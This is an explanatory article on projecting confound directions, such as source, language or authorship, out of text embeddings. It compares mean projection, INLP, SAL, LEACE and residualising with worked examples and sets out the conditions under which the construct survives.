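# Projecting confound directions out of text embeddings: when it isolates a construct and when it removes it

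## What it means to project a confound out of an embedding

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, that a machine-learning model assigns to a text. The numbers serve as coordinates, so a sentence, a tweet or a court ruling becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the model places similar texts close together. The thirteen models in *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) produce between 384 and 1,536 numbers per text, and one model in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) produces 2,048. Search systems use embeddings to find relevant documents, and social scientists use them to sort and measure collections of text too large to read. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, describes them as a standard tool of empirical economics, applied to product descriptions, labour-market histories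 and central bank communications.

A text's position in embedding space depends on its language, source, author and style as well as its subject, and these other attributes sometimes shift it enough to spoil a comparison. A common remedy is to project out the confound. The researcher estimates the direction along which the unwanted attribute varies, removes each text's component along that direction, and works with what remains.

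### Measuring how close two texts are

Most current embedding models start from a language model. In *Giga-Embeddings*, the model computes a vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), averages these vectors, and rescales the average to length one. Developers also train the model with a contrastive objective, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of dissimilar texts apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes this as the dominant training method.

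The usual way to compare two embeddings x and y is cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Dividing x · y by ‖x‖‖y‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

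A few strong directions in an embedding can dominate cosine similarity, whatever they encode. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen simple similarity measures on nineteen models. On the ten models whose embeddings spread fairly evenly over all directions, no alternative beat cosine by a usable margin. On the other nine, a few directions held much of the variation, and the best alternative had a rank correlation with the reference labels 0.055 higher than cosine's, on average. Projecting out those directions restored most of cosine's lost agreement with the labels.

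### Construct and confound

Suppose a political scientist wants to know which policy areas occupy American politicians, and has a collection of senators' tweets and another of summaries of congressional bills. The natural first step is to embed all the texts and run k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by distance. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, did this with 25 clusters and found that some were mostly tweets and others mostly bills. A tweet about immigration was near tweets about other topics and far from the immigration bills.

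Policy area is the construct here, the property the researcher wants to measure. Source is the confound (or nuisance attribute), another property that shapes the embedding and distorts the measurement. These labels depend on the research question, so a linguist comparing the language of social media with that of legislation would swap them.

In this case, a document's source leaves a strong trace in its embedding. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, trained a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, to tell bills from tweets. It scored 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

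Contrastive training probably contributes to this separation by source, even though it is meant to group texts by meaning. At each step, the model has to match each text in a batch with its partner. If the batch mixed tweets with statutes, the model could rule out many wrong partners by source alone and learn little about meaning. The training recipe in *Nomic Embed* (2024) avoids this shortcut by filling every batch from a single data source. Fan and colleagues suggest that, as a side effect, the sources may settle in separate regions, because training on few cross-source pairs does little to pull a tweet about immigration towards a bill about immigration. They similarly attribute the separation of languages to the large share of single-language text in training. This mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it.

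This separation is well documented for language. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether sentences with translations in 18 languages were closer to their translations or to unrelated sentences in their own language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. The embeddings came from a general language model that wasn't trained to produce them, so the separation may be worse than usual. But *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) shows the same separation by language in multilingual-E5-large, a model built for multilingual embedding.

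Embeddings also carry traces of authorship. In the French experiment, 96 passages each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar formed three compact groups. Each author's passages came from a single novel, so shared characters and settings may explain part of this grouping. Better evidence comes from a second corpus, in which language models rewrote the same stories about a bus journey in each author's style. These rewritings overlapped heavily, as expected from their shared subject, but not completely, and the imitations of Céline overlapped least.

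### The additive model

To reason about removal one needs a picture of how the attributes combine. Fan and colleagues write the embedding x of a document as a sum of four parts:

x = Az + Bc + Du + ε

Here z is the construct (policy area), c is the observed confound (source, which the researcher has recorded), and ε is noise. Any unobserved confound is u, such as the writer's party if nobody recorded it. The matrices A, B and D map the attributes to shifts in the embedding space, so the columns of B are the directions in which an embedding moves when the source changes from bill to tweet.

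The model also assumes that the four parts average zero and are uncorrelated with one another. For the political scientist, this means that tweets and bills must cover the policy areas in the same proportions, which is a strong assumption for real collections.

Multiplying two such sums gives sixteen products, and only one of them compares policy area with policy area. Another compares source with source, and it raises the similarity of any two tweets whatever their subject. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even in the most favourable case, where construct and nuisance occupy separate coordinates, a high cosine similarity mostly reflects a shared nuisance if the nuisance part of the vectors is much longer than the construct part.

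The linear picture has some theoretical support. Freyaldenhoven assumes that every document mixes a fixed set of topics in its own proportions, and proves that the average of the document's word embeddings is then an invertible linear function of those proportions. The proof is for an idealised embedding of single words, but he shows that Word2Vec, a widely used older method, recovers the same geometry up to a distortion. For the larger models now in use, additivity is a working assumption. The linear classifier's perfect score on tweets and bills fits that assumption well, but only for source.

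A researcher cannot tell from the embedding alone which direction corresponds to which factor. Li and colleagues adapt a known result from representation learning. If the hidden factors behind a text follow a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, a model that learns only from the texts cannot distinguish the true factors from any rotated mixture of them. The researcher therefore has to supply outside information, typically a label recording each document's source.

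### Removing one direction

Suppose the labels have yielded a direction v for the confound, scaled to length one. The projection replaces each embedding x with

x − v(v · x)

The dot product v · x is the distance that x extends along v. Multiplying v by this number gives the part of x that lies along v, which the formula subtracts from x. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), v · x is 2, and subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6). This remainder is perpendicular to v, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so applying the formula again changes nothing.

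This map is an orthogonal projection. Its kernel is what it deletes, here the line along v, and its range is the space of possible outputs, here everything perpendicular to v. To remove several directions at once, we choose perpendicular unit vectors that span them and subtract one such term for each. The deleted directions together form the confound subspace.

Three documents in two dimensions show the effect on similarity. Suppose the first axis encodes source, with tweets at 3 and bills at −3, and the second encodes content, with immigration at 1 and farming at −1. Then a = (3, 1) is a tweet about immigration, b = (3, −1) is a tweet about farming, and c = (−3, 1) is a bill about immigration. Each vector has length √10. The dot product of a and b is 9 − 1 = 8, so their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The dot product of a and c is −9 + 1 = −8, so their cosine is −0.8. By cosine similarity, the two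 tweets are very similar and the two immigration texts are nearly opposite.

If v = (1, 0), the source axis, the formula sets the first coordinate of every document to zero, so a and c both become (0, 1) and b becomes (0, −1).

| Pair | What the two share | Cosine before | Cosine after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | source | 0.8 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| a and c | content | −0.8 | +1 | 6 | 0 |
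| b and c | neither | −1 | −1 | 6.3 | 2 |

The ranking has reversed, and k-means, which uses distances, would now group the two immigration texts together. The values are this extreme because only one dimension remains, and in one dimension a cosine can only be 1 or −1. Removing one direction from an embedding with several hundred dimensions changes most similarities far less.

In this example, the projection does not change content because the source axis is known exactly and is perpendicular to the content axis. Real data may not meet these conditions. In the additive model, the corresponding requirement is that the columns of A have no component along the deleted directions. Fan and colleagues note that the projection may otherwise alter the construct's own contribution to the similarities. The unobserved confound u also stays in the embedding, except for any part that lies along v.

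### Where the practice comes from

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) made the technique well known, using embeddings of single words learned from Google News. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, computed the difference within each pair, and found the direction that explained most of the variation in those differences. This gender direction accounted for an estimated 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". For every word that should be gender-neutral, they subtracted the component along this direction with the formula above and rescaled the result to length one. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. They credit Ben Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler method that removed gender from the whole embedding. The difference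 still matters because projecting a direction out of every item also removes the attribute from items where it is part of the meaning.

*Authorless Topic Models* (Thompson and Mimno, 2018) clearly describes the problem of documents grouping by origin. A topic model is a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together, in the hope that each set marks a theme. On a collection of novels, it readily produces a "topic" of Harry, Ron and Hermione, which shows only which books belong to the Harry Potter series. Thompson and Mimno trained such models on 1,206 science-fiction novels and on opinions from the 50 US state supreme courts, and found that between 30 and 50% of the topics were tied to particular authors or courts. They did not regard these topics as errors, since a reader who knew nothing of the collection would learn from them. To reduce such topics, they did not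 use projection but randomly removed some occurrences of words that an author used unusually often before training the model. The resulting topics included one on magic and witchcraft that was absent from the untreated models of the same size.

Fan and colleagues combined the two lines of work by quoting Thompson and Mimno on the problem and addressing it by projecting confound directions out of document embeddings. By then researchers had better methods for finding those directions than using a few word pairs, including iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

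### What researchers use it for

One use is comparing pooled documents, such as the tweets and bills, when clusters or search results should span sources or languages. The confound can also be whether a human or a machine wrote the text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that search models can learn to favour machine-written passages over human ones, and that removing an embedding component aligned with that difference weakens the preference.

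Another task is scoring documents on a construct. Li and colleagues discuss scientific novelty, which researchers often measure as the distance between a new paper and earlier work. Two papers on the same topic will have similar embeddings however original the newer one is, so topic, which was the construct in the senators example, is the confound here. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) measures how far deleting toxic tweets shifts the remaining discussion in embedding space. The score is informative only if it reflects what people discuss and not merely how rudely they discuss it.

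The same formula can also remove confounds from a concept direction, a vector that represents an idea inside a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived such vectors for emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then took the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, which tend to track features such as topic and length, and projected them out of the emotion vectors. Here x is the emotion vector, and the model's representations of the texts don't change.

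## How the confound directions are estimated and removed

The formula x − v(v · x) requires a known direction v. In practice, a researcher must estimate v from a collection of embeddings and, usually, a label for each document, such as "tweet" or "bill". Most estimators in use today date from 2017 to 2023. They pick different directions, and some also move the embeddings along a different path.

### The difference between group means

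The simplest estimate is the difference between the average tweet and the average bill:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The confound direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean of the tweet embeddings and μ₀ is the mean of the bill embeddings. Dividing w by its length gives the unit vector v, and subtracting (x·v)v from each text embedding x removes its component along v. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The two means differ only along v, so they coincide after the projection.

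Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear model cannot detect the confound if tweets and bills have the same mean embedding. A linear model predicts the source from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. The average of this sum over a group equals its value at the group's mean, so if the two means are equal, the model's average output is the same for both groups, whatever its weights. Under a convex loss, such as squared error or the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises, replacing each prediction in a group with the group's average never increases the total loss. The model therefore cannot beat a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the means differ, some linear model does better than the constant.

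The guarantee covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose that after the projection every bill lies at 0 on some axis, nine tweets in ten lie at 1, and the tenth lies at −9. Both means are 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing from that axis. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of the documents correctly if the groups are equally large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group. They propose the Tukey median, a centre point that outliers barely move, but recommend the mean in practice because computing the Tukey median in hundreds of dimensions takes a great deal of computation.

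### Several groups or a numerical confound

A collection in 18 languages has 18 means, and a single difference cannot describe how they are spread. In general, n groups have up to n − 1 independent differences between their means. The cross-covariance matrix C collects them all. It has one row for each embedding coordinate and one column for each label, where a label is 1 if the document belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Each entry is the covariance between a coordinate and a label, which works out as

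C[i, j] = (share of documents in group j) × (mean of coordinate i in group j − overall mean of coordinate i)

Each column therefore points from the overall mean to one group's mean. With two groups, both columns lie along μ₁ − μ₀, and the method reduces to mean projection. A numerical confound such as document length or year can have its own column in the same matrix.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, built spectral attribute removal (SAL) on this matrix:

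1. Compute C from the embeddings and labels.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition, which factors C and returns perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in embedding space, ordered by how strongly each one covaries with the labels.
3. Project out the first k of these directions.

The number of directions to remove, k, is chosen by comparing their singular values, which measure their strength. Directions are added until the next one is weaker than the first by more than a set factor. Stopping early leaves some of the confound in place. Belrose and colleagues show that removing every direction with a non-zero singular value achieves linear guardedness.

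Shao and colleagues tested SAL on GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, with 7,500 male-associated and 7,500 female-associated words. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. Removing one direction made no difference, and removing two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%, close to chance. The need for a second direction is odd, because two groups have only one difference between their means. The data were probably not centred (shifted so that the overall mean is zero) before the calculation. The strongest direction would then mostly follow the average of all the words, and the gender difference would appear only in the second. Centring the embeddings first avoids removing an extra dimension.

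### Classifier weights

Another way to find the direction is to train a classifier to predict the confound and use its weights. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear classifier depends on a text only through θ · x, where θ is its weight vector. Projecting out θ makes this product zero for every text, so the classifier becomes useless. But a fresh classifier trained on the projected texts can often still find the confound along other directions, so the method repeats:

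1. Start with P = I, the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the confound from the projected embeddings Px, and take its weight vector θ.
3. Replace P with (I − θθᵀ/θᵀθ)P, which also deletes the direction θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than guessing the largest group.

With two groups, each round removes one dimension. On GloVe embeddings, 35 rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

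*Null It Out* also describes a variant for data with construct labels, such as profession labels for biographies. Gender may be undetectable in a whole collection of biographies and still be detectable among the nurses alone, so in each round the variant trains the classifier on documents from one randomly chosen profession. For the senators' tweets and the bills, this would mean training on one policy area at a time, so that each classifier compares tweets and bills with the same subject.

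INLP usually deletes more than necessary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the GloVe experiments and found that INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender, while mean projection took one. INLP's embeddings agreed better with human judgements of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489, against 0.373 for mean projection), but mean projection followed by several random projections gave the same improvement, so the gain had nothing to do with gender. When Belrose and colleagues used 18 part-of-speech tags as the confound, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from the embeddings of the language model BERT and still left the tags partly predictable, whereas their own method removed 17 dimensions. Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that the extra deletions can also destroy the construct.

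### Why the weights point elsewhere

INLP needs so many rounds partly because a classifier's weight vector is generally not the direction in which the confound moves the embedding. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this difference to neuroscientists, who often read large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task.

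Their simplest example carries over to text. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is the sum of a source effect and a length effect, and the second contains only the length effect. The best classifier for source subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels length and leaves source. Its weights are (1, −1), but source moves the embedding along (1, 0) because it affects only the first coordinate.

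Another of their examples, put in terms of the running case, has noisier data. Tweets centre on (1.5, 0) and bills on (−1.5, 0). Within each group, the two coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Source again moves the embedding along (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second coordinate gets the larger weight even though its mean is the same in both groups. It tends to fall when noise pushes the first coordinate up, so adding twice its value cancels part of the noise. The weighted sum correlates at 0.92 with the source label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

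Projecting out (1, 2) only shrinks the gap between the group means from 3 to 2.68. If the groups are normally distributed and equally large, a new classifier still identifies the source of 90% of documents, down from 99%. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining dimension, leaving no information in the embedding. Projecting out (1, 0) instead makes the means equal in one step and leaves the second coordinate intact.

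For two groups, the weights of a least-squares classifier are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ turns the vector away from directions with a lot of noise. Haufe and colleagues show how to undo this by multiplying the weights by Σ again. In the example, the first coordinate's variance over all documents is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so the calculation is

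first entry: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67

second entry: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The result, (2.67, 0), correctly points along (1, 0). Brain researchers still use this conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. It is unnecessary only when the difference between the means, μ₁ − μ₀, lies along a principal axis of the embeddings, which is rare because real embeddings have correlated coordinates.

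The choice of classifier can also distort the estimated direction. The original INLP experiments used a support vector machine, which maximizes the gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues explain that the texts at the edges of the groups determine this gap, and most of the interior texts don't affect the direction.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the resulting error in image models, where they could construct the true direction. For example, they added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and compared the model's representation of each image with and without the timestamp. At all 13 layers they examined and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. The weights separated the groups better, which is what the classifier is trained to do.

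### Adversarial search

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat removal as a game. One player chooses the weights θ of a linear model that predicts the confound y, and the other chooses a projection P that removes k dimensions and makes the prediction as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(y, θ · Px) over all documents

For linear regression, the exact solution to the minimax game is to remove the direction of the covariance between the embedding and the label. For two groups, this is again the direction of the difference between their means. In the same setting, INLP starts from the regression weights, so it generally removes more dimensions than the exact solution.

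No such formula was available for classifiers, and a numerical search over projections isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, so the set being searched isn't convex. Their method, R-LACE, enlarges the set to include all such averages. It then alternates between adjusting θ to reduce the loss and adjusting P to increase it, moving P back into the enlarged set after each adjustment. The researcher chooses k, ideally the smallest value that makes the loss as large as possible.

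Belrose and colleagues tested R-LACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, with gender as the confound. It removed gender almost perfectly but took about a hundred times as long as their own method. They also have a formula for the classification case, so there is now little reason to search for a linear projection as R-LACE does.

### Leading principal components

One method that needs no labels is to remove the directions along which the embeddings vary most. These are the leading principal components, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, computed after subtracting the mean embedding. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, subtracted the mean from word embeddings and projected out a few leading components, which improved the embeddings on word similarity, analogies and text classification in several languages. Arora, Liang and Ma (2017)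 similarly removed the first component from sentence embeddings.

These researchers wanted better general-purpose embeddings and were not targeting a particular confound. The procedure removes a confound only if the confound causes most of the variation. This is plausible for tweets and bills, which differ so much that a linear classifier separates them perfectly. But if policy area caused more variation than source, the same procedure would delete policy area, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced this risk in their work on emotion vectors by computing the components from emotionally neutral text, where emotion should cause little of the variation. Kiepura and colleagues examine more generally when label-free removal works.

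### LEACE

Mean projection and SAL make the group means equal, but many other maps do so too. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method of Belrose and colleagues, is the one that changes the embeddings least on average. It solves

minimise the average of ‖r(x) − x‖², subject to Cov(r(x), z) = 0

where z is the confound label and r is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift: r(x) = Px + b. By the rules of covariance, Cov(Px + b, z) = PC, where C is the cross-covariance matrix. The constraint is therefore PC = 0, so P must send every column of C to zero. This determines which directions P has to delete and leaves open where the remaining points land.

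The solution has three steps:

1. Whiten the data. Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. In the new coordinates, the embeddings have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The cross-covariance becomes WC.
2. Project orthogonally off the columns of WC. This removes everything that covaries with the label, as SAL does in the original coordinates.
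3. Unwhiten the result by multiplying by the inverse of W, and add the mean back.

Written as one formula, with Q for the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC, this is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

If some directions have no variance, W has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

The method whitens the embeddings because perpendicular directions in the original space can be correlated. When they are, an orthogonal projection deletes even the part of the removed coordinate that the remaining coordinates predict. After whitening, perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so the projection in step 2 deletes only what the remaining coordinates cannot predict, and unwhitening restores the rest.

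For two groups the formula simplifies. Writing s for the difference between the means and w = Σ⁻¹s for the least-squares classifier weights, we get

r(x) = x − s [w · (x − μ)] / (w · s)

LEACE thus uses both vectors from the example by Haufe and colleagues. It moves each text along s, the direction of the confound, and w determines how far. In the example, s points along (1, 0) and w along (1, 2), so LEACE subtracts x₁ + 2x₂ from the first coordinate of a text at (x₁, x₂), which moves the text to (−2x₂, x₂). The new first coordinate is the best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂. Mean projection moves the same text to (0, x₂). The mean squared change is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for mean projection.

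### Orthogonal and oblique projections

Applying LEACE twice gives the same result as applying it once, so it is a projection, but usually an oblique one. An orthogonal projection moves each point perpendicularly onto the space of outputs. In the example, LEACE moves each point horizontally onto the line x₁ = −2x₂. Its kernel is the line along s, the same as for mean projection, and its range is everything perpendicular to w. An INLP round that uses least-squares weights has the same range, but it moves the texts along w, which leaves the means unequal.

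LEACE is an orthogonal projection when whitening does not rotate the directions that LEACE deletes. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a special case, in which LEACE is the same as projecting out the difference of means if the embeddings have mean zero and identity covariance. For two groups, the general condition is that s lies along a principal axis of the embeddings. Classifier weights point in the direction of the confound under the same condition.

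Which projection is better depends on the next step of the analysis. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if the researcher then trains a linear model without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE and full-rank SAL have the same kernel, so they are interchangeable in that case. But the theorem doesn't cover k-means or cosine similarity, which depend directly on distances and angles. In the example, the texts (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) are 1 apart both before and after mean projection, but 2.24 apart after LEACE. Because the range can be chosen freely, Holstege and colleagues choose one that preserves the covariance between the embeddings and a construct label. They call their method SPLICE, and later work refers to it as SPLINCE.

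Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, prefer orthogonal projections because they preserve distances between neighbouring embeddings. But an orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two texts only if they do not differ along the deleted directions, and it shortens all other distances. An oblique projection, such as LEACE, can also lengthen distances. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the calculation broke down. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which does not undo the erasure because any weighted average of two maps with PC = 0 also satisfies PC = 0.

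In the same experiment, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured how many bits per byte it then needed to predict a text (lower is better). The unmodified model needed 0.69 bits, the model with LEACE 1.73, and the model with SAL, an orthogonal projection, 3.24. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. SAL may have done worse partly because it lacks the constant shift that LEACE uses to keep the overall mean in place. The choice between methods is less clear for document embeddings. LEACE changes the embeddings least on average, but it requires a good estimate of the whole covariance matrix. For embeddings of 768 numbers, this matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, so mean projection may be more reliable on a small collection.

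A non-linear model can still detect the confound after any of these linear methods, as the neural network did after INLP. Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD method addresses this by searching for an orthogonal projection that makes the groups' entire distributions match, not only their means. In the two-stage version, the first stage projects out the cross-covariance directions, which leaves d − n + 1 of d dimensions for n groups. The second stage removes more dimensions, down to a number the researcher sets. Keeping fewer dimensions hides the confound better but loses more of the other information in the embeddings.

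### Residualising

All the maps so far are fixed after fitting. The researcher estimates P and b once, from labelled documents, and can then apply them to any other document without knowing its label. Regressing the embeddings on the labels works differently. The researcher fits a linear regression for every coordinate of the embedding, with the confound labels as predictors, and keeps the residuals, which are the parts that the regression fails to explain:

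x′ = x − C Σz⁺ (z − mean of z)

Here Σz⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the covariance matrix of the labels. When the labels are groups, the regression predicts each group's mean, so the formula subtracts each document's group mean from its embedding and adds the overall mean. In the example, this moves every tweet by −1.5 along the first axis and every bill by +1.5.

Belrose and colleagues prove that residualising changes the embeddings least among all edits that remove their covariance with the label, including edits that use the label. The table compares each map's effect on a text at (x₁, x₂) in the example.

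| Map | New position | Remaining gap between means | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One INLP round, least-squares weights | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, 0.2x₂ − 0.4x₁) | 2.68 | 0.53 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 0 | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | 0 | 2.67 |
| Residualising, for a tweet | (x₁ − 1.5, x₂) | 0 | 2.25 |
| Residualising, for a bill | (x₁ + 1.5, x₂) | 0 | 2.25 |

Residualising shifts each group as a block and deletes no dimension, so the differences between two tweets remain exactly as they were. However, every document needs a label, including documents that arrive after the fitting. Label errors also matter more than they do with mean projection and LEACE, which ignore the label at this stage. If someone has mislabelled an average bill as a tweet, residualising moves it from (−1.5, 0) to (−3, 0), away from the other documents, when it should have moved to (0, 0). When a collection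 has several confounds, such as source and language, one regression can include all their labels, but it then subtracts only the sum of their separate effects. If tweets differ from bills in one way in English and in another way in French, the residuals keep the part of the difference that depends on language unless the regression also includes the combinations of source and language.

### What each method needs and guarantees

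In the table, n is the number of groups. The guarantees of linear guardedness apply to the documents used for fitting. On new documents, linear guardedness holds only approximately because the estimated means contain sampling error.

| Method | Needed for fitting | Label needed when applied | Dimensions removed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | Group labels | No | 1 for two groups, up to n − 1 in general | Linear guardedness |
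| SAL | Group or numerical labels, k | No | k | Linear guardedness if k is the rank of C |
| INLP | Group labels, a new classifier in each round | No | 1 per round for two groups, often dozens in total | Only that the classifiers it has trained no longer work |
| R-LACE | Labels, k | No | k | Exact for linear regression, none for classification |
| Principal components | Nothing beyond the embeddings | No | Researcher's choice | None concerning the confound |
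| LEACE | Group or numerical labels, covariance matrix | No | Up to n − 1 | Linear guardedness with the smallest average change of any affine map |
| LEOPARD | Group labels, number of dimensions to keep | No | Researcher's choice | Linear guardedness in the two-stage version, approximate matching of distributions beyond that |
| Residualising | Group or numerical labels | Yes, for every document | None | Linear guardedness with the smallest average change of any edit |

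## The conditions under which only the confound is removed

Linear guardedness concerns only the confound, so even mapping every document to the same point achieves it, though this also removes the construct. Whether the construct remains depends on what the confound is, how the embedding encodes it, how well the researcher can estimate its directions, and how close those directions are to the construct's. It also depends on whether the construct and confound are associated in the fitting sample, because an association tilts the estimated confound direction towards the construct.

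### The confound must not be part of the construct

Suppose the political scientist now wants to measure senators' ideology from their tweets and treats policy area as the confound. The aim is to compare how two senators talk about issues, regardless of which issues they discuss. Removing policy area works if senators choose their subjects for reasons unrelated to ideology, such as a hurricane in their state. But the choice of subject may itself express ideology. If one senator devotes 40% of her tweets to border security and another devotes 5%, and both word those tweets alike, removing policy area also removes the main difference between them.

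The additive model shows which part disappears. Let z be ideology and c policy area, and suppose that ideology influences the choice of subject, so that c = gz + h, where h collects all other reasons for the choice. Substituting this into x = Az + Bc + ε gives

x = (A + Bg)z + Bh + ε

Projecting out the columns of B removes Bh, as intended, but it also removes Bgz, the effect of ideology on the embedding through the choice of subject.

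The researcher cannot tell from the embeddings and labels whether this is a loss. Ideology and policy area would have the same covariance if a senator's home state shaped both, and policy area would then be an ordinary confound. The researcher has to know how the texts were produced and decide what "ideology" means. If it means only the way a senator frames an issue, Bgz is not part of the construct.

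Common definitions of a confound can include variables whose removal also removes part of the construct. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and affects the data. One of their examples is substance abuse in a study that identifies schizophrenia from brain scans. Substance abuse fits the definition whether or not schizophrenia contributes to it. If schizophrenia does contribute, removing substance abuse also removes an effect of schizophrenia on the brain.

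### The embedding must encode the confound linearly

*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) proves that linear guardedness, equal group means and zero covariance between embedding and label are equivalent. Linear removal therefore equalises only the group means. Suppose that on one axis half the bills are at −1, half are at 1, and every tweet is at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE does not change the axis. But squaring the coordinate gives 1 for every bill and 0 for every tweet, and k-means with three clusters would put the tweets in their own cluster.

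Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information in word embeddings can survive a removal that looks successful. They tested the embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. Of the remaining words, they chose the 500 that leaned most male and the 500 that leaned most female in the original embeddings. K-means with two clusters split these words by gender with 99.9% accuracy before the removal and 92.5% after it. The accuracy of a nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, fell only from 98.25% to 88.88%.

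After the gender direction is removed, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction changes most similarities between words very little, so words with the same stereotype stay together. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

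Their result combines two failures, because the projection left both linear and non-linear information about gender. With two clusters, k-means divides the space with a flat boundary, so an accuracy of 92.5% suggests that the groups' means still differed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had estimated their direction from a few word pairs, and projecting it out need not equalise the means of stereotyped words. The INLP experiments isolate the non-linear failure better, since a neural network still recovered gender after linear classifiers had fallen to chance.

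For topic, the theorem by Freyaldenhoven guarantees linear encoding, at least in averages of word embeddings. It represents each topic by a centroid, the average embedding of its words weighted by how often the topic uses them, and gives a document's position as

expected embedding = (share of topic 1) × (centroid 1) + … + (share of topic K) × (centroid K)

With three topics, every document's expected embedding lies in the triangle whose corners are the three topic centroids. In general, the expected embeddings for K topics span at most K − 1 dimensions. The expected embedding is linear in the topic shares because it averages word embeddings, and the linearity would hold even if the word embeddings were random. The topic shares can be recovered from it only if no two mixtures have the same expected embedding, which requires at least K − 1 embedding dimensions. Under those conditions, controlling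 for the embedding in a regression is valid exactly when controlling for the topic shares would be.

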